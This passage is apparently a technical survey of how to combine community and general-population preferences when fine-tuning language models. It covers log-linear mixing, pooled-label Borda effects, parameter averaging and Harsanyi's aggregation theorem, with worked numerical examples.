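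The formula assumes that both policies were trained with the same β. Suppose the developer trained the base policy with β = 1 and the niche policy with β = 2. The heavier penalty halves the niche policy's log-odds to −2.5. At λ = 0.2 the product then has log-odds of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so y wins, although neither λ nor anyone's preferences have changed.

It also depends on the shared reference model. If the policies started from different models, their product maximizes the mixed score minus penalties for moving away from each starting point, weighted 1−λ and λ. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyzes such penalties. A developer who multiplies in a community's model therefore blends in that model's starting point as well as the community's preferences.

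### Mixing Preference Optimization

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete method, Mixing Preference Optimization, on log-linear combination. The developer supplies one finished policy per objective. If the developer also supplies the weights, the method multiplies the policies as above and so computes a Harsanyi sum.

Otherwise the method picks the weights itself. It looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward across the objectives, less the KL penalty, is as high as possible. Wang and colleagues first subtract a constant from each reward for each prompt, because an objective with lower scores throughout would otherwise decide the result alone. They then prove that the best policy is still a product of the supplied policies, with weights that minimize the average of

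$$\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{niche}}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

over prompts x. An iterative algorithm finds these weights from sampled responses, without reinforcement learning.

In the 1-against-5 example with β = 1, this rule sets λ at about 0.38, and the model gives y 22% of the time. The weight depends only on the two policies, so the size of the niche group doesn't affect it. The result maximizes a weighted sum, as efficient policies generally do, but the weight comes from an egalitarian rule that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support.

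Wang and colleagues mainly tested this egalitarian version. In one experiment, they combined three objectives for an assistant built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The method matched or beat an existing way of protecting the worst-off objective, with much less computation. The plain-language summary of *MPO* likens the method to "averaging expert advice to reach a fair decision". Whether the decision is fair depends on the weights, and when a developer supplies them, the method gives no guidance on how to choose them.

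### Pooling labels

Standard preference fine-tuning fits one reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose base annotators supply 80% of the labels in the example and niche annotators 20%. The share of labels that favor y is

$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) = 0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.007 = 0.586.$$

The reward gap that fits this share is its log-odds, ln(0.586/0.414) = +0.35. The pooled reward model therefore scores y above z, even though z has the higher sum of group utilities.

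The reason is that a label records which response an annotator picked, not how strongly they preferred it. Once niche annotators pick z almost every time, a stronger preference barely changes the labels. If they preferred z by 50 units instead of 5, the mixed score of y would fall from 0.2 below z's to 9.2 below it, but y's share of the labels would only fall from 58.6% to 58.5%. With gaps of 1 and 5, the niche group must supply 32% of the labels before the pooled model favors z. If the rewards are added instead, z scores higher for any λ above one sixth.

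With more than two responses, pooling amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled labels ranks responses by Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this, assuming unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any response.

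Halpern and colleagues, who trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, give a short proof. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws alternatives. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot improve the fit any further. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

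The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimization, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid it. The paper illustrates how Borda scores differ from average reward with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user. The Borda scores below follow from the rewards in that example if the dataset contains each length equally often and a comparison of a length with itself counts as a tie.

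| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | **1.33** | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | **0.502** |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | **1.33** | 0.499 |

Type A strongly favors long summaries, type B strongly favors short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium length. A Harsanyi sum with equal weights ranks short and long first, but pooled labels rank medium first. Medium's lead under pooled labels is tiny because the annotators' choices are noisy. If each annotator always picked the response with the higher reward, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons with each of the others.

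Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", though some developers may consider it an advantage. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over deep support, and a medium summary is arguably a sensible choice for a mixed audience. In the 1-against-5 example, however, there is no compromise response, and pooling selects the response that the niche group strongly opposes.

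A stronger objection is that the pooled ranking depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Suppose two equally common types of user give response y₁ rewards of 6 and 3, y₂ rewards of 1 and 9, and y₃ rewards of 4 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so a sum with equal weights ranks y₂ first. Shirali and colleagues calculate that if y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled responses, pooled training also ranks y₂ above y₁, but at 4% it ranks y₁ above y₂. The order reverses even though no user's preferences have changed, and more data would not help.

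Survey data show both effects. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way. The Borda ranking put the third option first, although each group ranked that option second or third. The average reward put "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each option served as an alternative changed the Borda winner.

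Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which pooling could do harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

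Aouad and colleagues describe the distortion as a change in people's weights. They assume that utility is linear in a response's features and that the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is proportional to the average variance of their choices, so the people who are most certain get the least weight. For example, someone who picks y 73% of the time has a variance of 0.197 on that pair, while someone who picks it 0.7% of the time has a variance of 0.007.

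The distortion shrinks when preferences are weak, because the logistic function is nearly linear around zero. If both gaps in the example are divided by ten, the base population prefers y by 0.1 and the niche group prefers z by 0.5. The weighted sum is then −0.02, and the pooled log-odds are −0.018. Pooling is therefore a reasonable substitute for adding rewards when the annotators' choices are close to coin flips. It fails when a group consistently rejects certain answers, which is when a community is most likely to want its own model.

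Keeping the two groups' labels apart solves only part of the problem. If members of the niche group disagree among themselves, the niche reward model pools their labels, and its score is no longer their average utility. The labels alone can't show this disagreement, because the same 58.6% would appear if everyone preferred y by 0.35. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can produce the same pooled data.

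Developers can choose a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority vote. Responses then rank by how many of these votes they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct training losses that correspond to several classical voting rules. In the 1-against-5 example, any rule that follows the majority on a single pair chooses y, since 58.6% of the labels favor it.

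### Choosing at random between two policies

A developer can also keep both policies and draw one for each query, using the base policy with probability 1−λ and the niche policy with probability λ. The model then gives each response with probability

$$(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{niche}}(y \mid x).$$

This averages probabilities, whereas adding rewards averages log probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the base policy always gives y and the niche policy always gives z, so the model gives y 80% of the time. Its average mixed score is 0.84, compared with 1.0 for a model that always gives z. A random choice between two policies can never score higher than the better one, because its score is a weighted average of theirs.

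Random choice can also miss compromises that both groups prefer. In the house question, both groups prefer C to a coin flip between A (ordinary mortgages) and B (interest-free finance only). With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, random choice gives C 4% of the time, compared with 66% for the log-linear combination.

One clear advantage of the random choice is that it doesn't require a common scale. Tripling the niche group's utilities doesn't change its favorite response, so without a penalty the blend doesn't change either. A developer who doubts that anyone can compare strength of preference between groups might prefer the random choice for that reason, but would then be giving up on a Harsanyi sum.

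Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that training on pooled labels has the same effect on everyone's average welfare as picking a random labeler for each query and answering as that person would. They assume that utilities are linear in fixed features, that training and deployment involve the same mix of queries, and that the model chooses between two responses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. In the example, a random labeler picks y 58.6% of the time, as does the pooled model at β = 1. The equivalence holds for averages over all queries, so the two procedures may differ on a particular query.

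Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that picks responses by coin flip. Pooling gives y 58.6% of the time, which raises the base population's welfare by 0.09 units and lowers the niche group's by 0.43. The weighted total is −0.017, slightly worse than the coin flip, whereas always giving z would score +0.1. A smaller β makes pooling worse because training then amplifies y's small lead in the pooled reward. At β = 0.1, y appears 97% of the time.

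If each labeler always picks their preferred response and the labelers' shares are the same for every query, the procedure becomes what economists call a random dictatorship, in which one person drawn at random decides the answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the average effects of this lottery, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need to store a model for each person. They also prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. The worst cases resemble the 1-against-5 example, where a small group cares strongly and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

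Such cases may be uncommon. The same paper examines people's choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The extreme pattern did not appear in any of the four datasets, so random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. In the chatbot data, pooled training, random dictatorship and even the policy that maximized total welfare each left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than the coin flip would have.

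Random choice also affects whether people have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, since a false report can change which response has the highest Borda score. Nobody gains by lying under random dictatorship, because a person's report matters only when that person decides. The first result applies to a model that always gives the top-ranked response, and the second to a model that gives responses in proportion to the labels.

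### Averaging model parameters

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can fine-tune one copy of a model for the base population and another for the niche group, then add (1−λ) times the first copy's parameters to λ times the second's. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a low-compute substitute for adding rewards. It needs one training run per reward, and the developer can choose λ afterwards.

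A model's outputs are not usually a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two models' parameters may not average their outputs. For example, a tiny network might have two parameters, a and b, and log-odds for y equal to their product, ab. The reference model has a = 0 and b = 1, so it gives y and z equally often. Training for the base population leads to (1, 1), with log-odds of 1. Training for the niche group leads to (−5, 1), with log-odds of −5. In this case, averaging at λ = 0.2 gives (−0.2, 1), with log-odds of −0.2, which equals the Harsanyi sum.

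Flipping both signs in the niche model gives (5, −1). Its log-odds are still −5, so it behaves the same. But the average is now (1.8, 0.6), with log-odds of +1.08, so the blended model gives y 75% of the time. Two niche models that behave identically can therefore produce blends that favor opposite responses.

Shi and colleagues prove that parameter averaging is not guaranteed to find the best policy for a weighted sum. They note that averaging parameters is the same as log-linear combination if the models differ only in a final linear layer. Their example of failure is a self-attention layer, which determines how a model relates the words in its input. Flipping the signs of two matrices in one model's layer leaves its output unchanged but can make the averaged model perform badly.

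Sign flips this drastic are unlikely if both models start from the same pretrained one and stay close to it. Rame and colleagues rely on this closeness. They hypothesize that the averaged model scores at least as high on every reward as a random choice between the original models would, and that varying λ traces out the efficient trade-offs. Both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified mathematical setting, and their experiments mostly agree. On two summarization tasks, they measured how far the trade-offs fell short of an ideal point (lower is better). On news articles, averaging parameters scored 0.367 and training on summed rewards scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

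The 1-against-5 example shows a limit of the first hypothesis. When only y and z are available, any gain for one group is a loss for the other. The averaged model can therefore match the random choice for both groups only if it gives y exactly as often as the random choice does, which is 58.6% of the time at β = 1. A model that computed the Harsanyi sum would give y 45% of the time, leaving the base population worse off than under the random choice.

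The more recent *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats conflict between objectives as the main difficulty. It argues that models trained on conflicting preferences interfere with each other when averaged, so it removes conflicting pairs before training. For each pair, it lists how much each objective favors the chosen response, treats the list as a vector, and measures how closely its direction matches that of equal gains for all. With two objectives, the strictest threshold it discusses keeps only pairs on which both agree. The paper reports better trade-offs than existing methods. For a niche group, though, that threshold would delete both y-over-z and z-over-y from the data, along with every other disagreement that λ is supposed to settle.

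Results conflict on whether pooling data or averaging parameters works better. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of merging models with 3 ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, and found that merging worked better. In *AutoMixAlign* (2025), two algorithms that adjust the data mixture during training both beat merging at every tested weight in two of three setups. In the third, one algorithm came first, but a merged model beat the other. Both papers compare benchmark scores, so neither shows which method comes closer to a weighted sum of two groups' utilities.

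### Discounting strong disagreement

Some developers depart from a plain sum on purpose. In Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, the method described earlier, Oh and colleagues discount a country's labels when they contradict a general-purpose reward model. If annotators chose y₊ over y₋, the label's weight in training is

$$W = \min\!\big(e^{(r_{\text{gen}}(y_+)-r_{\text{gen}}(y_-))/T},\; 1\big),$$

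where r_gen is the general model's reward and T controls how sharply the weight falls. A label that agrees with the general model has full weight. In the example, a niche label for z contradicts a general preference of 1 unit for y, so at T = 1 its weight is 0.37. If the general preference were 3 units, the weight would be 0.05.

A Harsanyi sum already counts the base population's strength of preference through U_B. This formula uses it again to discount the niche group's labels. The niche group's strength of preference does not affect the weight, which is 0.37 whether its members prefer z by 5 units or 50.

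Oh and colleagues defend the discount by arguing that a label that contradicts a strong general consensus is more likely to be a mistake, and that a model that follows a country's most divergent preferences may become biased. But when they separately tested pairs where a country's choice conflicted with the general model, the discount lowered agreement with the country. Ordinary fine-tuning agreed with the country on 27% of these pairs, weighting alone on 18%, and the tuned method, which also filters the data, on 29%. Filtering for disagreement without any discount raised agreement to 63%, but accuracy on all of the country's pairs fell to 47%, below chance.

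The method's benefit also varied with the reward model. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent one, the best version averaged 63.0 on the countries' own preferences, compared with 62.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

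## Whether annotators and groups have suitable utilities

Adding two reward models gives a Harsanyi sum only if each reward model represents preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Annotators compare single responses and never lotteries, so their labels can't show whether they obey the independence or continuity axioms. When people do choose between gambles, they often depart from expected-utility theory, for instance by misjudging very high and very low probabilities, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. Repeated labels can, however, show whether an annotator has a stable preference between two responses.

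### Unstable and incomplete preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard fine-tuning procedure described earlier.) In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two near-identical exchanges. In 136 of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In 281 comparisons of prompts with the same meaning, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time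 and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 conflicting ratings of identical exchanges. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. They attributed four to careless or confused rating and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe annotation in general, since the sample contained only conflicting ratings and the sorting was a matter of judgment. They expect labels to be fairly reliable when one response is clearly better, but less reliable on questions about values, which are usually the reason a niche group wants its own model.

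The Bradley–Terry model can accommodate some instability. If an annotator picks A over C in 75% of contexts, the model assigns a preference of ln 3, or about 1.1 units, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. Non-attitudes are a bigger problem because they shrink the fitted reward gaps, especially large ones. In the earlier example, the base population prefers y by 1 unit, the niche group prefers z by 5, and λ is 0.2. If 30% of the labels in each group are coin flips, the fitted gaps fall to 0.67 and 1.70. The mixed score then favors y by 0.2, although the true utilities favor z by 0.2.

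A person can also have a settled view that two options cannot be ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A gap differs from indifference. Suppose a borrower can't decide between A (ordinary mortgages) and B (interest-free finance only) in the house question. An indifferent borrower would prefer A if a useful table of fees were added to it. If the borrower still can't decide, they have a preferential gap, which violates the completeness axiom.

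Pairwise labels hide gaps in an annotator's preferences because the annotator has to pick one of the two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward scale is reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade one consideration against another. In the house question, an observant Muslim has to weigh money against religious duty, and there is less reason to expect that they know how to trade one against the other.

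### Labels that apply a standard

Developers often ask annotators which response is less harmful or follows the instructions better, rather than which one they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgments "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A person can judge a response harmless and still dislike it.

What such labels are for is the subject of Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators:

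- **Extension**: annotators apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for. The team behind OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened annotators for agreement with them.
- **Evidence**: labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is harmful, or about what a community believes or prefers. Coyne places early work at Anthropic here, because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.
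- **Authority**: labels count because of who the annotators are, much as votes in a legislature do. Coyne argues that this requires a random or representative sample of the population, and probably the developers' consent.

Linear mixing makes sense if the labels express a population's preferences, whether as evidence of those preferences or as an exercise of authority, and much less sense otherwise. If annotators extend the developers' judgment, U_B and U_N are two estimates of what the developers want, and any disagreement between them is an error to correct. If the labels are evidence about whether an answer is harmful, a group's weight should depend on how reliable its members are. The experts in Qatar who judged answers against an Islamic normative framework supplied evidence about that framework. A developer who used their labels as U_N would be adding judgments based on a framework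 to the public's preferences, which Harsanyi's theorem does not justify.

Annotators may not know which role they have. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standards to apply. Annotators may also interpret the same word differently. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the difference. If a religious community reads "helpful" as "useful to someone who keeps our rules" and the general public reads it as "informative", a blend of their labels combines answers to two different questions.

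### Three kinds of preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate three things that people call preferences. Welfare preferences concern only what is good for the person who has them. All-things-considered preferences cover everything the person cares about, including morality and law. Elicited preferences are whatever a developer's method records. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to welfare preferences.

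In the paper's example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers is a fair way to estimate immediate enjoyment but a poor way to decide whether the model should generate the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

The theorem applies to any preferences that satisfy its premises, but the choice between welfare and all-things-considered preferences can change which response scores higher. Suppose that, relative to z, response y benefits each member of the base population by 1 unit and harms each member of a separate niche group by 1.5 units. At λ = 0.2, y has the higher mixed score on welfare preferences, by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Now suppose members of the base population also care about the niche group's loss, half as much as about their own gain. Their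 all-things-considered preference for y is then 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and z has the higher mixed score, by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because the niche group's loss now counts in both terms of the sum.

Annotators' labels can also omit other people's losses or even count them as gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a model trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. A higher λ sometimes helps. Suppose a demeaning joke pleases 90% of the base population by 1 unit each and hurts the targeted 10% by 5 units each. The average is +0.4, so the base population's utility favors telling the joke, but blending in the targeted group with any λ above 0.074 reverses the result. If the niche group is instead a community that enjoys jokes about some third group, a higher λ makes matters worse, so someone still has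 to judge which preferences should be included.

### The appeal to idealized preferences

Defenders of the theorem can answer that its axioms describe ideally rational preferences, so careless ratings don't count against it. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes this argument about people's extrapolated preferences. It calls the axioms "extremely rudimentary" compared with our intuitions about equality, which it considers untrustworthy.

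Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. When people's preferences change because they learn something, an AI system can aim at the better-informed preference. But people also drift into new values or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A convert's old and new preferences may both be well informed, in which case the developer can't use idealization to choose between them.

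It is also doubtful that ideal rationality would remove preferential gaps. The usual argument that it would is the "money pump". Suppose a person can't rank A against B, or B against A⁻, a slightly worse version of A. They might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, ending up worse off than at the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite replies by Thornley and Petersen, who point out that the person can prevent this loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up A for B, they would refuse A⁻. Their choices would then depend on what they turned down before, but that seems bearable. If the replies succeed, even a perfectly rational person may lack a single utility function.

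A developer who accepts the idealization still has to estimate ideal preferences from ordinary labels, and filtering those labels can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. This gap may be partly an artifact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The paper leaves open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

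### The theorem without complete preferences

Economists have extended Harsanyi's theorem to people with preferential gaps. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives each party a set of utility functions instead of one. The party finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q only if every function in its set agrees. Danan and colleagues note that the sets can also represent an observer's ignorance, since a party may have complete preferences that the available data only partly reveal. Developers who rely on pairwise labels are often in that position.

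Suppose the niche group is undecided about how good response C is. One of its utility functions puts C at 0.6 and the other at 0.2. Both put B at 1, and both put A and the unreadable response D at 0. The group therefore can't compare C with a lottery that gives B 40% of the time and D otherwise. The base population still has a single utility function, with A at 1, C at 0.7, and B and D at 0. These are the mixed scores at λ = 0.4:

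| Response | With C at 0.6 for the niche group | With C at 0.2 for the niche group |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary mortgages | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| B: interest-free only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: both, explained | **0.66** | 0.50 |

If the blend follows every weak preference that both groups share, then, subject to a technical condition, each of the blend's utility functions is still a weighted sum of one function from each group's set. But the developer may use either column of the table, and λ alone no longer determines whether A or C wins. Danan and colleagues add that the weights are less tightly determined than in the original theorem.

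Pareto indifference, the weaker condition that suffices in Harsanyi's theorem, now constrains almost nothing, because undecided people are rarely exactly indifferent. In this example, no two different lotteries leave both groups indifferent, so any scores for the four responses would satisfy the condition.

In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) object that the developer may ignore some of a party's utility functions. They add a second condition, under which the blend must not rank p at least as high as q if no party does. Every combination of the parties' functions must then appear in the blend with some set of weights. If those weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for both columns of the table, the blend can't rank A against C. A reward model gives each response a single number, so it can't leave A and C unranked.

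*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) also drops continuity. This matters for religious communities because a believer may refuse even a tiny chance of sinful advice, however much convenience it brings. With strong independence as the only expected-utility axiom, the paper still derives a sum, although its terms may be lists of numbers in which the first entry takes priority over the rest. One of its further conditions lets an undecided group block a ranking. If the niche group can't compare two responses and the base population finds the first at least as good as the second, the blend must not rank the first at least as good as the second.

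A developer who needs one score per response must fill the gaps, and Danan and colleagues show that doing so is compatible with the Pareto condition. Filling them is still a choice about the niche group's values, and λ doesn't record that choice.

### Majorities and averages

Even if every annotator had a perfect utility function, it would not follow that a group has one. People often equate what a group wants with what most of its members want, but majority preferences can violate transitivity. Suppose a niche group has three members:

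- The first ranks A above C and C above B.
- The second ranks C above B and B above A.
- The third ranks B above A and A above C.

Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A. No utility function can represent that cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They model annotators as drawing their rankings at random from a shared distribution. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The chance that some response beats every other by a majority shrinks towards zero, and with three annotators it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses.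 A close-knit community may agree more than these random draws suggest, so we can't infer from this result how often real groups' majority preferences contain cycles. But a developer can't assume that they contain none.

Averaging the members' utilities avoids the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe each annotator as having an unobserved reward function. If each of these is an expected-utility function, so is their average, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. A developer can therefore let U_B and U_N be the average utilities of the two groups' members. The Borda ranking that comes from pooled labels is also free of cycles. But to average utilities, the developer needs a common scale for the people within each group, even before comparing the two groups.

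When group utilities are averages, the Pareto condition is also less clearly about unanimity. Suppose half of the niche group values response C at 1.0 and the other half values it at 0.2, for an average of 0.6. Everyone in the niche group values response C′ at 0.6, and everyone in the base population values both responses at 0.7. Each group's average is the same for C and C′, so the condition requires the blend to be indifferent between them. Yet half of the niche group strictly prefers C and the other half strictly prefers C′. Requiring indifference here assumes that gains and losses within a group cancel out, which is close to what the theorem was supposed to establish.

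Some communities have an institution that can speak for them, such as a church council or a rabbinical court. Its rulings might be coherent enough to define a utility function, but U_N would then represent the institution, and members who disagree with it would have no weight of their own.

The developer can avoid the difficulty by applying Harsanyi's theorem directly to individuals and requiring the Pareto condition only for preferences that everyone shares. This gives a weighted sum of individual utilities, with one weight per person. Linear mixing is a special case that also assumes all members of a group have the same weight.

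### What the mixing weight means per head

Suppose the base population has N members, including the n members of the niche group, and write u_i for person i's utility. With group averages as the two terms, the mixed score is

$$U_\lambda = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{base}} u_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{niche}} u_i.$$

A person outside the niche group appears only in the first sum, with weight (1−λ)/N. A member of the niche group appears in both, with weight (1−λ)/N + λ/n. Dividing the second weight by the first shows how many times as much a niche member counts as anyone else:

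$$1 + \frac{\lambda N}{(1-\lambda)\,n}.$$

For a niche group of 1,000 people in a base population of 1,000,000, a modest-looking λ gives a large ratio:

| λ | Weight of a niche member relative to anyone else | Niche group's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 54 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 251 | 20.1% |

At λ = 0.2, each member of the niche group counts 251 times as much as anyone else, which somebody who hears "20% for the community" is unlikely to guess. That ratio may be defensible for a model that only the niche group will use, though who is entitled to choose it is a separate question.

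If the niche group lies outside the base population, nobody counts twice. The weights per head are (1−λ)/N and λ/n, so at λ = 0.2 the ratio is 250. Everyone has equal weight when

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N} = \frac{\lambda}{n}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{N+n},$$

which is about 0.001 here. A developer who uses this formula for a niche group that is already inside the base population makes each of its members count exactly twice as much as everyone else. In that case, the only value that treats people equally is λ = 0.

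The ratios also depend on averaging utility within each group. If the developer sums each group's utility instead, λ = 0.2 gives a niche member 1.25 times the weight of anyone else when the niche group is part of the base population, and a quarter of the weight when it is not.

A small group can lose even when each of its members has a large weight. Suppose the niche group is part of the base population, λ = 0.2, and everyone else prefers A to B by 1 unit. Each niche member has 251 times the weight of anyone outside the group, but the group holds only 20.08% of the total weight, so B wins only if niche members prefer it by more than 3.98 units on average.

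*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different benchmark. (NLHF, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a policy that no rival policy can beat in pairwise comparisons.) The benchmark groups people by their favorite response and requires the model to give each favorite with a probability of at least a fixed fraction of the group's population share. If that fraction is 1 and only the 1,000 niche members favor B, the model gives B 0.1% of the time. Linear mixing with equal weight per person would always give A unless the niche members cared about 999 times as much as the others.

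Both benchmarks depend on headcounts, and Kim and colleagues show that pairwise choices don't always reveal them. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pairwise contest is then a tie. Every contest is also a tie if half rank them C, A, B and half B, A, C, even though C is now the favorite of half the population rather than of nobody. To know how much weight λ gives each person, a developer therefore needs to record which annotators belong to which group and how large each group is.

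## Unanimity when people hold different beliefs

Even if both groups have suitable utilities, the argument for linear mixing depends on the Pareto condition, under which the blend follows any preference the groups share. This condition is hard to fault when people agree about the facts, but doubtful when two groups favor the same thing because they make opposite predictions.

Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as Pitis points out. The assumption is harmless for lotteries over responses, because the model's behavior fixes those probabilities. But the value of a response often depends on facts that people dispute, such as what users will do after reading it.

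### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a developer proposes that the model answer inheritance questions by setting out civil and religious law side by side. The base population would like more families to choose civil law, and the niche group would like more to choose religious law. The two groups disagree about whether most readers of the comparison will choose civil law. If most do, the proposal is worth +1 to the base population and −1 to the niche group, compared with the current answers. If most do not, the values are reversed.

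The base population gives the claim a probability of 0.85 and the niche group gives it 0.15. Each group therefore expects to gain:

$$\text{Base: } 0.85(1) + 0.15(-1) = +0.7, \qquad \text{Niche: } 0.15(-1) + 0.85(1) = +0.7.$$

The developer uses λ = 0.2 and gives the claim a probability of 0.4. The mixed utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 if the claim is true and −0.6 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.4(0.6) − 0.6(0.6) = −0.12. Because this is negative, the developer should reject a proposal that both groups support, which violates the Pareto condition.

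Adopting one group's beliefs doesn't solve the problem. With the base population's probability of 0.85, the developer would approve the side-by-side answers but could still reject a different proposal that both groups favor. For example, a proposal might be worth +0.1 to the base population in either case, and −1 or +1 to the niche group as before. The base population expects to gain 0.1 and the niche group expects to gain 0.7, but the developer would reject the proposal because it expects 0.8(0.1) + 0.2(−0.7) = −0.06.

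In fact no probability works. Let a proposal give the base population b_T if the claim is true and b_F if it is false, and give the niche group n_T or n_F. A developer who gives the claim a probability of q scores the proposal at

$$0.8\,[q\,b_T + (1-q)\,b_F] + 0.2\,[q\,n_T + (1-q)\,n_F].$$

If the four payoffs can vary independently, the Pareto condition requires this score to be a weighted sum of the two groups' own expected utilities, 0.85b_T + 0.15b_F and 0.15n_T + 0.85n_F. Matching the base population's terms gives q = 0.85, but matching the niche group's terms gives q = 0.15. The score can therefore meet the condition only if it gives one group no weight and adopts the other group's beliefs.

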